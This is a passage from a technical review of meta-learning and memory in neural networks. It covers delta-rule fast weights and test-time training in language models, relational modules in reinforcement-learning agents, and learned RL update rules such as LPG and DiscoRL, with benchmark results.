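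These layers usually process the input in chunks. They compute all the gradients in a chunk from the memory as it stood at the start of that chunk, then add them up. This is fast on parallel hardware but weakens the correction. If the writes of 3 and 5 at key (1, 0) fall into the same chunk, both start from an empty memory, and a linear memory returns 8 again. Designers therefore often add *sliding-window attention*, which is ordinary attention to only the most recent tokens, to supply recent information that the memory has not yet stored. Linear delta-rule layers avoid the problem because their updates can be computed exactly in parallel.

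Tandon and colleagues, whose language models start from meta-learned weights, also changed what the memory learns. Their method, TTT-E2E, drops the keys and values and trains part of the model directly to predict the next token. In models with 760 million parameters, this change lowered the prediction loss from 2.818 to 2.805, compared with 2.827 for sliding-window attention alone. The amount of memory mattered more as texts got longer. Updating six of the 24 layers was enough to keep up with full attention, but updating one or three was not.

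In most of these models, each layer has a private memory. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave all layers one shared memory, so that an early layer can read what a late layer wrote in the previous chunk. The model with 760 million parameters scored 27.9 per cent on RULER, a set of retrieval tests with texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. That was 2.1 points more than with private memories of the same total size, and the best result among the models with a fixed memory size. Its prediction loss late in long texts was about as low as full attention's, but Cai and colleagues warn that a model can predict text better without retrieving more.

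### Recall against full attention

Tandon and colleagues tested retrieval directly by hiding a pass key in a long text. The models in the table have 3 billion parameters, and all except the first combine their memory with a sliding window of 8,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of pass keys each model found.

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
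| Sliding window only | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| TTT-E2E | 100 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 6 |
| *Share of the text inside the window* | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |

The fast-weight models' scores almost exactly match the share of the text that the window covers. Apparently they found the key when it was inside the window and almost never otherwise, so their fast weights added nothing to exact recall. With random identifiers in texts of 128,000 tokens, full attention found 64 per cent and TTT-E2E found 3 per cent. But TTT-E2E predicts such long texts well, so its fast weights must store something useful, perhaps a text's subject and style.

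Fast weights can retain details without help from attention. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet-2 without any attention retrieved 97.8 per cent of single needles in texts of 8,000 tokens, twice the length it had trained on. When they added a sliding attention window of 2,000 tokens, the figure fell to 27.4 per cent, again close to the share of needles inside the window. This is probably because the window handles most exact recall during training, so the outer loop does little to train the fast weights for it.

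Several similar items are much harder to store than one. In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters always found a lone needle in 16,000 tokens, but succeeded only 3.4 per cent of the time when there were decoys. The worked example shows the same interference on a smaller scale.

Hwang and colleagues tried to improve recall through training. Ordinary pretraining only scores the model's prediction of the next token, so it gives little direct reward for keeping information that the model needs much later. Their method, REFINE, picks places in a text where the model is uncertain, has it write a short continuation and rewards it for staying close to the real one. After this training, the DeltaNet still found only 8.8 per cent of needles among decoys at 16,000 tokens, compared with 7.8 per cent after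 the same amount of ordinary training. On questions about several documents, the average relative gain was about 20 per cent, but the scores only rose from 6.0 to 6.8 on one test and from 7.2 to 9.0 on another.

On real documents, Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 29.9 per cent across six retrieval tasks, compared with 38.1 per cent for an ordinary transformer of the same size. The version of Gated DeltaNet-2 with a sliding window reached 42.3 per cent, but the texts were cut to 2,000 tokens and fitted inside the window, so this result is little evidence of long-range memory.

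### Hybrids and released models

Combining fast weights with full attention is more promising, because attention retrieves exact details while fast weights can track a changing state. If β can be as large as 2, writing the value 0 at a key that holds 1 gives 1 + 2 × (0 − 1) = −1, and writing 0 again gives 1. A single entry can therefore record whether an event has happened an odd or even number of times, however long the input, which standard attention can't do in general. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (Irie, Yau and Gershman, 2025) therefore argues that both memories should receive every input at the same time. If the fast weights only receive what has dropped out of the attention window, they can't track the current state.

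Released language models with delta-rule layers are hybrids of this general kind. Tandon and colleagues name Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear as the large-scale test of Gated DeltaNet. Most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the rest use full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H instead uses Mamba-2 layers, which let old content fade but don't correct it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models contain such layers.

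There is some evidence that a better update rule still helps when full attention is available. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained three hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters that differed only in their fast-weight layers. The hybrid with Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.7 per cent on tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense, compared with 61.3 per cent for Kimi Delta Attention and 60.1 per cent for Mamba-2.

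### Fast weights in reinforcement learning

In an early large test in 2021, Irie and colleagues replaced the LSTM in a standard Atari agent with a small Recurrent Delta Net and trained the agent separately on each of 20 games. After 50 million steps, the new agent was better than the LSTM agent on 12 games and worse on 3. After 200 million steps, it was clearly better on 9 and clearly worse on 6, so part of its advantage was faster early learning. It matched or beat an additive linear transformer on 18 of the 20 games at both points.

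Doubling the size of the Recurrent Delta Net helped in three of four games where the LSTM had been ahead. In Battlezone, for instance, its score rose from about 11,000 to 28,000, against 25,000 for the LSTM. In Berzerk, its score stayed at a third of the LSTM's. These results concern memory within a game, not adaptation to new tasks.

Designs that work for language models may not work as well in reinforcement learning. Irie and Gershman report from unpublished work that letting stored memories fade, which helps language models, made agents worse in certain games. One possible reason is that an agent may need a fact from the start of an episode at the end. They recommend trying DeltaNet both with and without gates.

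*Plastic networks*, which Thomas Miconi and colleagues introduced in 2018, give every connection a fixed part and a changing part:

$$\text{effective weight}_{ij} = w_{ij} + a_{ij}\, h_{ij}$$

The trace h grows when the units at both ends of the connection are active together and otherwise fades. The outer loop learns the fixed weight w and the plasticity a, which determines how much the trace affects the connection. Some connections can therefore remain stable while others change with experience. In a later version, the network also controls when its connections may change. A plastic network has less control over what it stores than a fast-weight programmer does, because the activity of its units supplies the keys and values.

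*Hypernetworks*, a term coined in 2017, are networks that generate the weights of another network. Irie and Gershman consider this the same basic idea as fast weight programming. Many hypernetworks output only scaling factors for the rows or columns of an existing weight matrix, which again avoids generating every entry. The recurrent meta-RL agents that generate their policy's weights also use a hypernetwork.

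A self-modifying network changes the weights that control its own changes. In 2021, Irie and colleagues built a simple version by turning a DeltaNet's slow weights into fast weights programmed by another slow network. This two-level network did no better than an ordinary DeltaNet on a standard language test. Extra levels of learning are easy to design, but they are useful only on tasks where the way the network stores information should itself change during use.

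### METTA and memory on two time scales

*METTA*, from October 2026, applies test-time training to meta-RL. Its agent receives the same inputs as RL². Within an episode, two layers use small networks as memory and update these networks' weights, the fast weights, with a gradient step on the inputs at every time step. At the end of the episode, the agent saves the final output as a summary and resets the fast weights to their learned starting values. In later episodes, it uses attention to look up useful summaries. The policy receives the current state and information from both memories. The outer loop trains the whole system by policy gradient, including how the fast weights are updated.

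This division reduces computation because the agent attends to a few episode summaries instead of thousands of steps. With episodes of 500 steps, the inner memory took about 2.2 milliseconds per step, while TrMRL, a transformer agent, took 9.2. The transformer was faster with very short contexts because it didn't have to train a memory while acting.

The experiments compared METTA with RL², MAML, PEARL, VariBAD and three transformer agents. Each method had the same number of interactions with the environment and five training runs. On the held-out task families of Meta-World's ML10 and ML45, METTA succeeded on more than 50 per cent of attempts, up to about 40 percentage points more than the other methods. Those methods ran with the default settings from their published code, which may not suit the limited training budget, so some of METTA's lead could be due to tuning.

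The ablations show which parts of METTA produced these results. PointMaze in the table is a maze of 7×7 cells with a reward only at a hidden goal.

| Change to METTA | PointMaze, new start and goal positions | ML10, held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| No fast-weight updates | Large drop | Little difference |
| No memory across episodes | Much slower learning | Success stays near 30 per cent |
| Ordinary recurrent network or Mamba as inner memory | Lower | Clearly lower |
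| Additive linear attention as inner memory | Almost catches up late in training | Also much better than the recurrent network and Mamba |
| One-layer instead of two-layer memory network | Much lower | Somewhat lower |

Fast weights help in the maze because the agent has to remember where it has already searched. METTA visited 45 per cent of the maze's open cells, compared with 33 per cent for TrMRL, which went through the same cells in every episode. Fast weights also helped in ML1 Push, a robot task with a hidden goal. The agent with fast-weight updates did much better in the first episode, before it had any summaries to consult, and the version without updates was still behind after 25 episodes.

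Fast weights matter less in ML10 because the goal is visible. Switching off their updates made little difference there, so fast-weight learning during the test can't explain most of METTA's success on ML10's held-out families. The memory across episodes contributed more. The choice of inner network still mattered, probably because it affected what the outer loop learned during meta-training. The maze and the hidden-goal task are much better evidence of adaptation through test-time training than the results on held-out families, which *METTA* presents as evidence for it.

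## Modules that reason about relations between objects

How well an agent's learning transfers to a new task depends partly on how its network processes a single scene. A *relational module* is a part of a network that computes over pairs or sets of objects instead of one undivided input. It can let an agent apply what it learned from one arrangement of objects to many others. It isn't a meta-learner, because nothing in it has to change during a trial.

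### One function for every pair

Suppose a network has to decide whether any key in a room fits one of the locks. A fully connected network receives the scene as one long vector, with a fixed block of entries for each object and separate weights for each entry. Learning to match a key in the first block with a lock in the second doesn't help it when the key is in the third and the lock in the fifth. It has to learn the same relation separately for every pair of positions, up to 36 times for six objects and 400 times for twenty.

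Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, proposed the *Relation Network*, which learns the relation once and applies it to every pair:

$$\text{RN}(O) = f_\phi\Big(\sum_{i,j} g_\theta(o_i, o_j)\Big)$$

Here O is the set of objects, and f and g are small networks. In the example, g could output 1 if its first input is a key and its second a lock of the same colour, and 0 otherwise. With a red key, a blue key and a blue lock, one of the nine ordered pairs gives 1, and f turns any sum above zero into "yes". Listing the objects in a different order doesn't change the sum.

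The main test was CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple solids, with questions such as whether a cube and a cylinder are made of the same material. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, reduced each picture to a grid of cells. The model treated each cell as an object, without being given labels for the actual objects in the picture. The function g also received an encoding of the question.

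The Relation Network answered 95.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 92.6 per cent for people and 68.5 per cent for the best earlier model that had learned only from images and questions. Santoro and colleagues got 76.6 per cent from that earlier design after tuning it themselves, so 19 points is a fairer estimate of the improvement than 27. They also built a simpler test that separates relational questions from the rest. On the relational questions, a convolutional network followed by ordinary layers reached 63 per cent, while the version with a Relation Network exceeded 94 per cent, though both did well on questions about a single object.

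Outperforming people on CLEVR is weak evidence of general visual ability. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) reports that a CLEVR object contains less than 7 bits of relevant information. It also notes that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of cells, so irrelevant pairs can outweigh useful ones in the sum. An 8×8 grid already has 4,096 pairs.

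### Attention between the parts of a scene

Attention, which transformers use to look back over earlier steps, can also relate the objects in one scene. Each object, or *entity*, gets a query q, a key k and a value v, and its output is

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where d is the length of the key vectors. The score between q and k is a learned relation, and the same weights produce it for every pair. Unlike the plain sum in a Relation Network, the softmax lets an entity nearly ignore the others that don't matter to it. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) proves that attention layers are a form of graph neural network, in which connected nodes exchange information. In ordinary self-attention every node is connected to every other.

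In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) built this mechanism into an agent that learns from pixels. Two convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of cells. The agent adds each cell's horizontal and vertical position to its features and treats the cells as entities. An attention block then updates all the entities, using two to four heads, each with its own set of queries, keys and values. For each entity, a small network processes the heads' combined output, and the block adds the result to the entity's old features.

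The agent can apply several such blocks in a row with the same weights. The first block relates pairs of entities, and the next can relate two entities through a third, because each entity now contains information about others. After the last block, the agent keeps the highest value of each feature across all cells (*max-pooling*), and a few ordinary layers turn the result into a policy and a value estimate. The control agent used convolutional blocks instead of attention, so each of its layers could only relate neighbouring cells.

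### Box-World

The DeepMind team designed Box-World to require this kind of reasoning. It is a 12×12-pixel room containing a loose key and several boxes. Each box is two coloured pixels, one for its lock and one for the key inside. A key opens a lock of the same colour and then disappears. One box contains a white gem. The agent earns 1 point for opening a box on the path to the gem and 10 for the gem itself. If it opens a wrong box, it loses 1 point and the level ends.

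Suppose the agent holds a red key and sees three boxes:

| Lock | Contents |
|---|---|
| Red | Blue key |
| Red | Green key |
| Blue | Gem |

The red key fits two boxes, one holding a green key that opens nothing and the other a blue key that opens the box with the gem. The agent should take the blue key and then the gem, for 12 points in total. One round of attention is enough to work this out if it compares every boxed key with the locks, because only the blue key has a match. If the green key opened another box with a key inside, both keys would have a match, and the agent would need more rounds to trace which chain leads to the gem.

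Training levels had up to four boxes on the correct path and up to four wrong branches. One attention block was enough when the wrong branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes required more blocks. The relational agents solved over 98 per cent of levels, and the control agents less than 75 per cent. In one of the attention heads, most of the attention weight from each key went to the locks it could open.

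Zambaldi and colleagues then tested the agents on new kinds of level without further training:

| Test | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 boxes on the correct path | Over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes | Over 88% | 0% |
| Key-lock pairs never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

Sharing weights between pairs of objects lets a relation carry over to new positions, but not necessarily to new colours. The last test therefore shows that the agent had learned to compare colours instead of memorising which ones go together. The colour pairs were not entirely new, though, as they had appeared on wrong branches in training. Opening them there lost the agent a point, so the control agent may have learned to avoid them, which would help explain its very low score.

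### StarCraft II mini-games

The second test used seven small scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II, such as gathering resources or winning a skirmish. The table gives mean scores. The column for earlier agents gives the better of two published results where both exist.

| Mini-game | Human grandmaster | Earlier agents | Control agent | Relational agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Beacon | 28 | 26 | 27 | 27 |
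| Collect Mineral Shards | 177 | 104 | 187 | 196 |
| Find and Defeat Zerglings | 61 | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| Defeat Roaches | 215 | 132 | 295 | 303 |
| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 727 | 125 | 602 | 736 |
| Collect Minerals and Gas | 7,566 | 3,351 | 5,055 | 4,906 |
| Build Marines | 133 | 6 | 120 | 123 |

The relational agent set new records on six of the mini-games and outscored the grandmaster on four. But the control agent also beat the grandmaster on two of those four and tied on another. The relational module made a large difference only in Defeat Zerglings and Banelings. Most of the progress over earlier agents must have come from things both new agents shared, including a better training algorithm, more tuning and longer training. The paper describes the relational agent as equal to or better than the control agent on every mini-game, but the control agent scored higher on Collect Minerals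 and Gas in the paper's own results.

Generalisation was also weaker than in Box-World. Agents that had learned to collect minerals with two marines were tested with five. The best medium-sized relational agent did better than the control, but results varied widely between training runs, and the advantage was smaller in larger networks.

### Memory slots that attend to each other

An agent may also have to relate things it saw at different times. Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues (2018), in *Relational recurrent neural networks*, divided a recurrent network's memory into slots, the rows of a matrix M. When a new input x arrives, every slot attends to all the slots and to the input:

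$$\tilde{M} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{M W_q\,([M;x]\,W_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[M;x]\,W_v$$

The notation [M; x] means the memory with the input added as an extra row. The queries come only from the slots, so the result has the same size as M however long the input gets. Gates like those in an LSTM then control how much of each slot to replace.

In one test, the network received eight random vectors and had to identify, for example, the third farthest from vector 5. This requires comparing distances as well as storing the vectors. The relational memory reached 91 per cent accuracy, while an LSTM and a network with a separate external memory stayed below 30 per cent. In a version of Box-World where the agent sees only a 5×5 window, the relational memory solved 98 per cent of levels, compared with 73 per cent for a convolutional LSTM.

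In a simplified Pac-Man game, the relational memory scored 677 and the LSTM 550 when they saw only a 5×5 window. With the whole maze in view, the scores were 1,159 and 598. Seeing the whole maze demands less memory, so the larger lead there suggests that part of the benefit came from relating objects on the screen. The network also predicted text better than LSTMs did, but it had just one memory slot for that task, so interaction between slots can't be the reason. Santoro and colleagues cautioned that they couldn't say which part of the design caused the improvements.

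### The dispute over built-in structure

These results support the view that networks generalise better if their designers build in the idea of objects and relations. A year later, *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), also from DeepMind and with some of the same researchers, made a strong case for the opposing view, that a flexible network with enough capacity and training will learn such structure when it is useful. Their agent had no relational module, only three convolutional LSTM layers that it ran three times before every action. After 200 million steps, it solved about 80 per cent of Box-World levels. The best purely convolutional network solved about 50 per cent and the relational agent less than 10 per cent, although the relational agent could learn the task well with more training.

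The comparison undermines the claim that Box-World needs a relational module, but it doesn't cover longer chains or unfamiliar key-lock pairs, where the relational agent had its largest lead. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible explanation for the lead on longer chains. They trained small networks that apply one block repeatedly, without a relational module, and tested them on puzzles needing more steps than the training puzzles. These networks generalised better than ordinary deep networks with up to five times as many parameters. The relational agent's blocks also shared weights, so applying the same block repeatedly may have contributed to its success.

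Guez and colleagues also tested Value Iteration Networks, whose layers imitate a classic planning algorithm. That algorithm suits mazes but not the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The table shows the percentage of levels solved in each.

| Network | Maze, 1 million steps | Maze, 10 million steps | Sokoban, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Iteration Network | 80 | 97 | 56 |
| Repeated convolutional LSTM | 30 | 99 | 99 |
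| Ordinary convolutional network | 3 | 90 | 92 |

In the maze, the built-in algorithm was worth a large head start that more training erased. In Sokoban it was a handicap.

Self-attention has largely avoided this problem because it assumes little about how the parts of the input are related. Any part can relate to any other, and training determines which relations matter. The 2018 agent took this mechanism from the transformer, which was first built for translation and has since become the general-purpose architecture for text, images and many agents. Today's large models therefore contain relational modules in the 2018 sense, but it is still unclear whether adding more structure helps.

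More explicit relational designs have had mixed results. Kucuksubasi and Surer (2020), in *Relational-Grid-World*, compared self-attention with PrediNet, a module that outputs explicit relations between pairs of objects. The two performed about equally on small Box-World levels, though PrediNet's relations were easier to read. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes that an extra attention mechanism for relations had helped mostly on purely relational tasks, and only modestly in language modelling.

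Details outside the attention blocks can matter as much as those inside them. Brothers (2025, *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*) retrained transformers on a small Box-World with four ways of combining the final outputs. Max-pooling, the 2018 agent's method, was the best when the input contained only the keys, locks and other entities, and the worst when it contained every pixel. Max-pooling easily picks out the white gem, which has the highest possible value in every colour channel, but the light grey background in the full-pixel input is nearly as bright.

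### Object-based agents in 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent test for reinforcement learning, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compares agents that differ only in how they receive the positions of objects. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer a list of the objects in an Atari game, with their types, positions and velocities. One version used screen coordinates. The other subtracted the position and velocity of an *anchor*, usually the player's character, from those of each object. If the player is at (1, 0) and a target is at (1, 5), the target's relative position is (0, 5), and it stays (0, 5) if they move to (3, 4) and (3, 9).

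They trained every agent for 40 million frames on each of 13 games, with five runs per game. The table below gives interquartile means of the human-normalised scores. The last two columns show how much performance the agents lost, without retraining, when the picture moved slightly and when the game itself changed.

| Agent | Score | Loss, shifted picture | Loss, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
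| Fully connected network, screen coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Fully connected network, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, screen coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |

A plain transformer with perfect information about the objects did worse than a network that saw only pixels. Attention could in principle have worked out the objects' relative positions, but it evidently didn't learn to do so well enough in the training available. Subtracting one vector doubled the transformer's score, though a few games account for much of that gain. The subtraction directly makes the transformer resistant to shifted pictures, so the altered games are a better test of robustness. On those games, the pixel network held up almost as well as the transformer with the subtraction.

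In Tag, a simple chasing game, the transformer caught its target 22.4 times per episode with the player as anchor and 1.8 times with absolute coordinates. With a fixed landmark as anchor, it caught the target 1.4 times, although this also keeps the input the same when the whole scene shifts. The benefit therefore came from measuring positions relative to something that matters for the decision. Derstroff and colleagues chose the anchors by hand and read the objects from the game's memory, neither of which is possible for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

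Agents that have to discover objects for themselves face a harder problem. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained a model that divides a robot's camera image into objects and predicts how they will move. It reconstructed images about as well as or better than DreamerV3, a leading agent without object structure. But the policy trained on it did worse at lifting a cube, learning to reach the cube but struggling to grasp it, probably because the cube's representation began to change as the arm came close. The experiment had only two training runs per agent.

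The effect of scale is clearest in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well models answer questions about images of objects whose combination of shape, size and material was absent from training. A transformer answered the questions from either the 256 feature vectors of a standard image encoder or seven *slots*, which summarise the same features object by object. The harder training sets contained fewer combinations. The table gives percentage accuracy on one of three image collections.

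| Question-answering transformer | Input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Standard features | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 layers | Object slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| 5 layers | Standard features | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| 5 layers | Object slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots clearly helped the small transformer, but they helped the larger one much less, and it did better without them on the easy set. On the other two collections, the larger transformer did at least as well with standard features as with slots in five of six comparisons. Slots also helped more when there were fewer training images. Object structure can make up for some missing data, variety or computation. With the small transformer, slots trained on the medium set even beat standard features trained on the easy set, which had about twice as many combinations. But object structure cannot fully replace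 variety. When Kapl and colleagues trained a model on the true properties of every object, its accuracy on new combinations still fell notably if it had seen few combinations in training.

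## Learning the reinforcement learning rule itself

In the methods described so far, a person wrote the algorithm that turns rewards into weight changes. For example, RL² trains its network with an ordinary policy gradient, and MAML learns only the initial weights for ordinary gradient steps. An outer loop can also learn the *update rule*. It trains the rule on many agents, and the learned rule then trains new agents from random weights. These agents may still need millions of environment steps, unlike agents that adapt through memory, but a better rule lets them learn more from each step.

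### Tuning settings by meta-gradient

The most modest version keeps a hand-designed rule and learns its settings. Let η stand for the settings and L_η for the loss they define. One update changes the agent's weights from θ to θ′ = θ − α∇L_η(θ). If J is the agent's performance after the update, the *meta-gradient* is

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = \Big(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')$$

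This is MAML's outer gradient again, but it changes the settings instead of the starting weights.

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) reports that researchers first tuned the discount factor γ and the bootstrapping factor λ this way, and that later work learned extra rewards and auxiliary prediction tasks. The bootstrapping factor determines how soon a return switches from observed rewards to the value function's estimate.

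The number of updates used to calculate the meta-gradient matters. Suppose an agent has one weight, which starts at 0 and should be 1. Each update moves it a tenth of the way towards a target η set by the rule. The right target in the long run is 1. But a meta-gradient calculated over one update pushes η to 10, because only that target brings the weight to 1 in a single step. If the agent keeps using this target, its weight ends up near 10. With 20 updates, η settles at 1.14.

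Looking further ahead reduces this bias but takes more memory, and the gradient may vanish or explode during backpropagation. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note that researchers therefore usually cut the calculation short and accept some bias.

### Learning the loss function

The next step is to learn part or all of the loss. FRODO, the method in the 2020 paper on meta-gradients, learns a whole objective while the agent trains. Another example starts from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be the *advantage*, meaning how much better the action did than expected. PPO maximises ρA minus a penalty on large changes:

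$$\max\big(0,\; (\rho - \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon))\, A\big)$$

The clip function limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, the agent gains by raising ρ from 1 to 1.2. At ρ = 1.5 the penalty is 0.3, so the objective is still 1.2 and the agent gains nothing by raising ρ above 1.2.

Learned Policy Optimisation (2022) replaces this penalty with a small neural network that receives seven combinations of ρ and A. The network is built so that its output is never negative and is zero when the policy hasn't changed, which preserves some of PPO's theoretical guarantees. The researchers then studied the trained network and wrote a formula that behaves similarly and can be used in its place.

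### Learned Policy Gradient

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), a DeepMind team learned the whole update rule, including what the agent should predict. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a neural network with parameters η. The outer loop chooses η to maximise the return at the end of an agent's training:

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[\, G(\theta_N)\,\big]$$

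Here 𝓔 is an environment, θ₀ the agent's random starting weights and θ_N its weights after N updates with the rule.

The agent outputs its policy and a prediction vector y, which is a probability distribution over a set of categories. Nobody specifies what the categories mean. An LSTM reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, so that its output for each step can depend on what happened afterwards. For every step it produces a number π̂ and a target ŷ, and the agent's weights change in the direction

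$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, \hat{\pi}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \beta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(y_\theta(s_t)\,\|\,\hat{y}_t\big) \big]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient with π̂ in place of the return. The second term, weighted by β, moves the prediction towards its target. The LSTM's inputs include predictions for later states, so it can learn to build estimates from other estimates, as temporal-difference learning does. The outer loop determines whether y becomes something like a value function.

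LPG's inputs include rewards, predictions and the probability of the chosen action, but not the observation or the probabilities of other actions. The same rule can therefore train agents with different kinds of observations and different numbers of actions. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a rule learned in toy environments was then used to train agents on Atari games.

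### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is a much larger version of this idea. The paper's project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a population of agents in different environments that all learn through one shared *meta-network*. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its update rule is random at first.

Each agent has five kinds of output. The meta-network sets the targets for three of them:

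| Output | Meaning | Source of its target |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π(s) | Probability of each action | Meta-network |
| Prediction y(s) | None specified | Meta-network |
| Prediction z(s, a) | None specified, one vector per action | Meta-network |
| Action value q(s, a) | Expected return after an action | Hand-designed formula |
| Policy prediction p(s, a) | The agent's policy at the next step | The agent's own next policy |

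The agent's loss measures how far its outputs are from these targets:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[ D(\hat{\pi}, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat{y}, y_\theta) + D(\hat{z}, z_\theta) \big] + L_{\text{aux}}$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and L_aux covers the last two outputs in the table. If an agent chooses left and right with equal probability and the meta-network's target is 80 per cent left, the first term makes the agent choose left more often. LPG could only make the action taken more or less likely, whereas DiscoRL sets a target for the whole policy.

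The meta-network has two recurrent parts. One processes a trajectory, and the other carries memory between updates throughout the agent's life, so the rule can change as training progresses. Asystemoffields gives the rule's size as 754,778 parameters in *disco-103*, a community port of the released rule.

The meta-objective is the expected performance J(θ) of agents trained with the rule, and its gradient is approximately

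$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[ \Big(\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \eta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \Big]$$

To compute the first factor, the DeepMind team backpropagated through 20 consecutive agent updates. They estimated the second with an ordinary actor-critic method, which combines a policy gradient with a learned value function. The memory-saving method of Kemaev and colleagues helped make this practical for hundreds of agents at once. Each agent trained for 20 to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it, so the outer loop used data from agents both early and late in training.

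### What people supplied

People designed the action values and the rule for learning them, so the meta-network didn't have to discover reinforcement learning from nothing. That rule, Retrace, estimates returns from experience collected by an older policy. It gives less weight to what followed an action if the current policy is less likely to take that action than the older one was. If the older policy took an action half the time and the current one would take it a tenth of the time, corrections from later steps count at most a fifth as much. According to Asystemoffields, the meta-network's inputs include advantages, so it also has a ready-made measure of which actions worked well.

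Even the form of the action values reflects earlier research. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, shows that the agent represents each value as a distribution over 601 bins, numbered from −300 to 300, after compressing large values with

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\big) + 0.001\,x$$

A return of 99 becomes 9.099, so the target puts about 90 per cent of the probability on bin 9 and 10 per cent on bin 10. This lets one agent design handle games with very different scores.

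People also chose the environments and their rewards, the network architectures, the form of the loss and the outer-loop algorithm. Given these choices, the outer loop learned how to compute targets for the policy and what the two free predictions should represent. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions had come to represent things such as upcoming large rewards and how random the policy was about to become.

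### Results on familiar and unfamiliar environments

The team first ran discovery on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that agents trained from scratch with the resulting rule, Disco57, reached an interquartile mean human-normalised score of 13.86. This was better than earlier hand-designed rules, but Disco57 was tested on the same games used to discover it.

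Transfer to other environments is better evidence that a learning rule is general. Disco57 also did well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Adding ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, to the training environments produced a stronger rule, Disco103. Both rules transferred to Crafter, a survival game, and NetHack, a complex dungeon game, neither of which was used to discover either rule. They also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those in the discovery runs.

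LPG had shown that a rule discovered in toy tasks can transfer to Atari. In the DiscoRL experiments, a rule discovered in grid worlds did much worse on Atari than one discovered in richer environments.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) puts the experience needed to find the best Disco57 rule at about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. This equals about three evaluation runs on each game, at 200 million steps per run, and a researcher testing ideas by hand could easily use more.

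### Independent tests of DiscoRL

DeepMind released the code and weights of Disco103, and other researchers have tested the rule in small environments. No one seems to have independently reproduced the full discovery run or the Atari result.

Gaspard came closest by repeating the discovery procedure on a small scale. The agents trained for a total of 225 million steps in 16 games made from random neural networks. The resulting rule, GREMLIN, trained better agents than the untrained meta-network did on all 26 test games, 10 of which were not used in discovery. This confirms that the procedure can improve a random rule, though the experiment had only one discovery run.

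Gaspard also compared both learned rules with DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learns action values, on six standard tasks. The table gives mean scores after 4 million steps, with five agents per rule, and higher scores are better.

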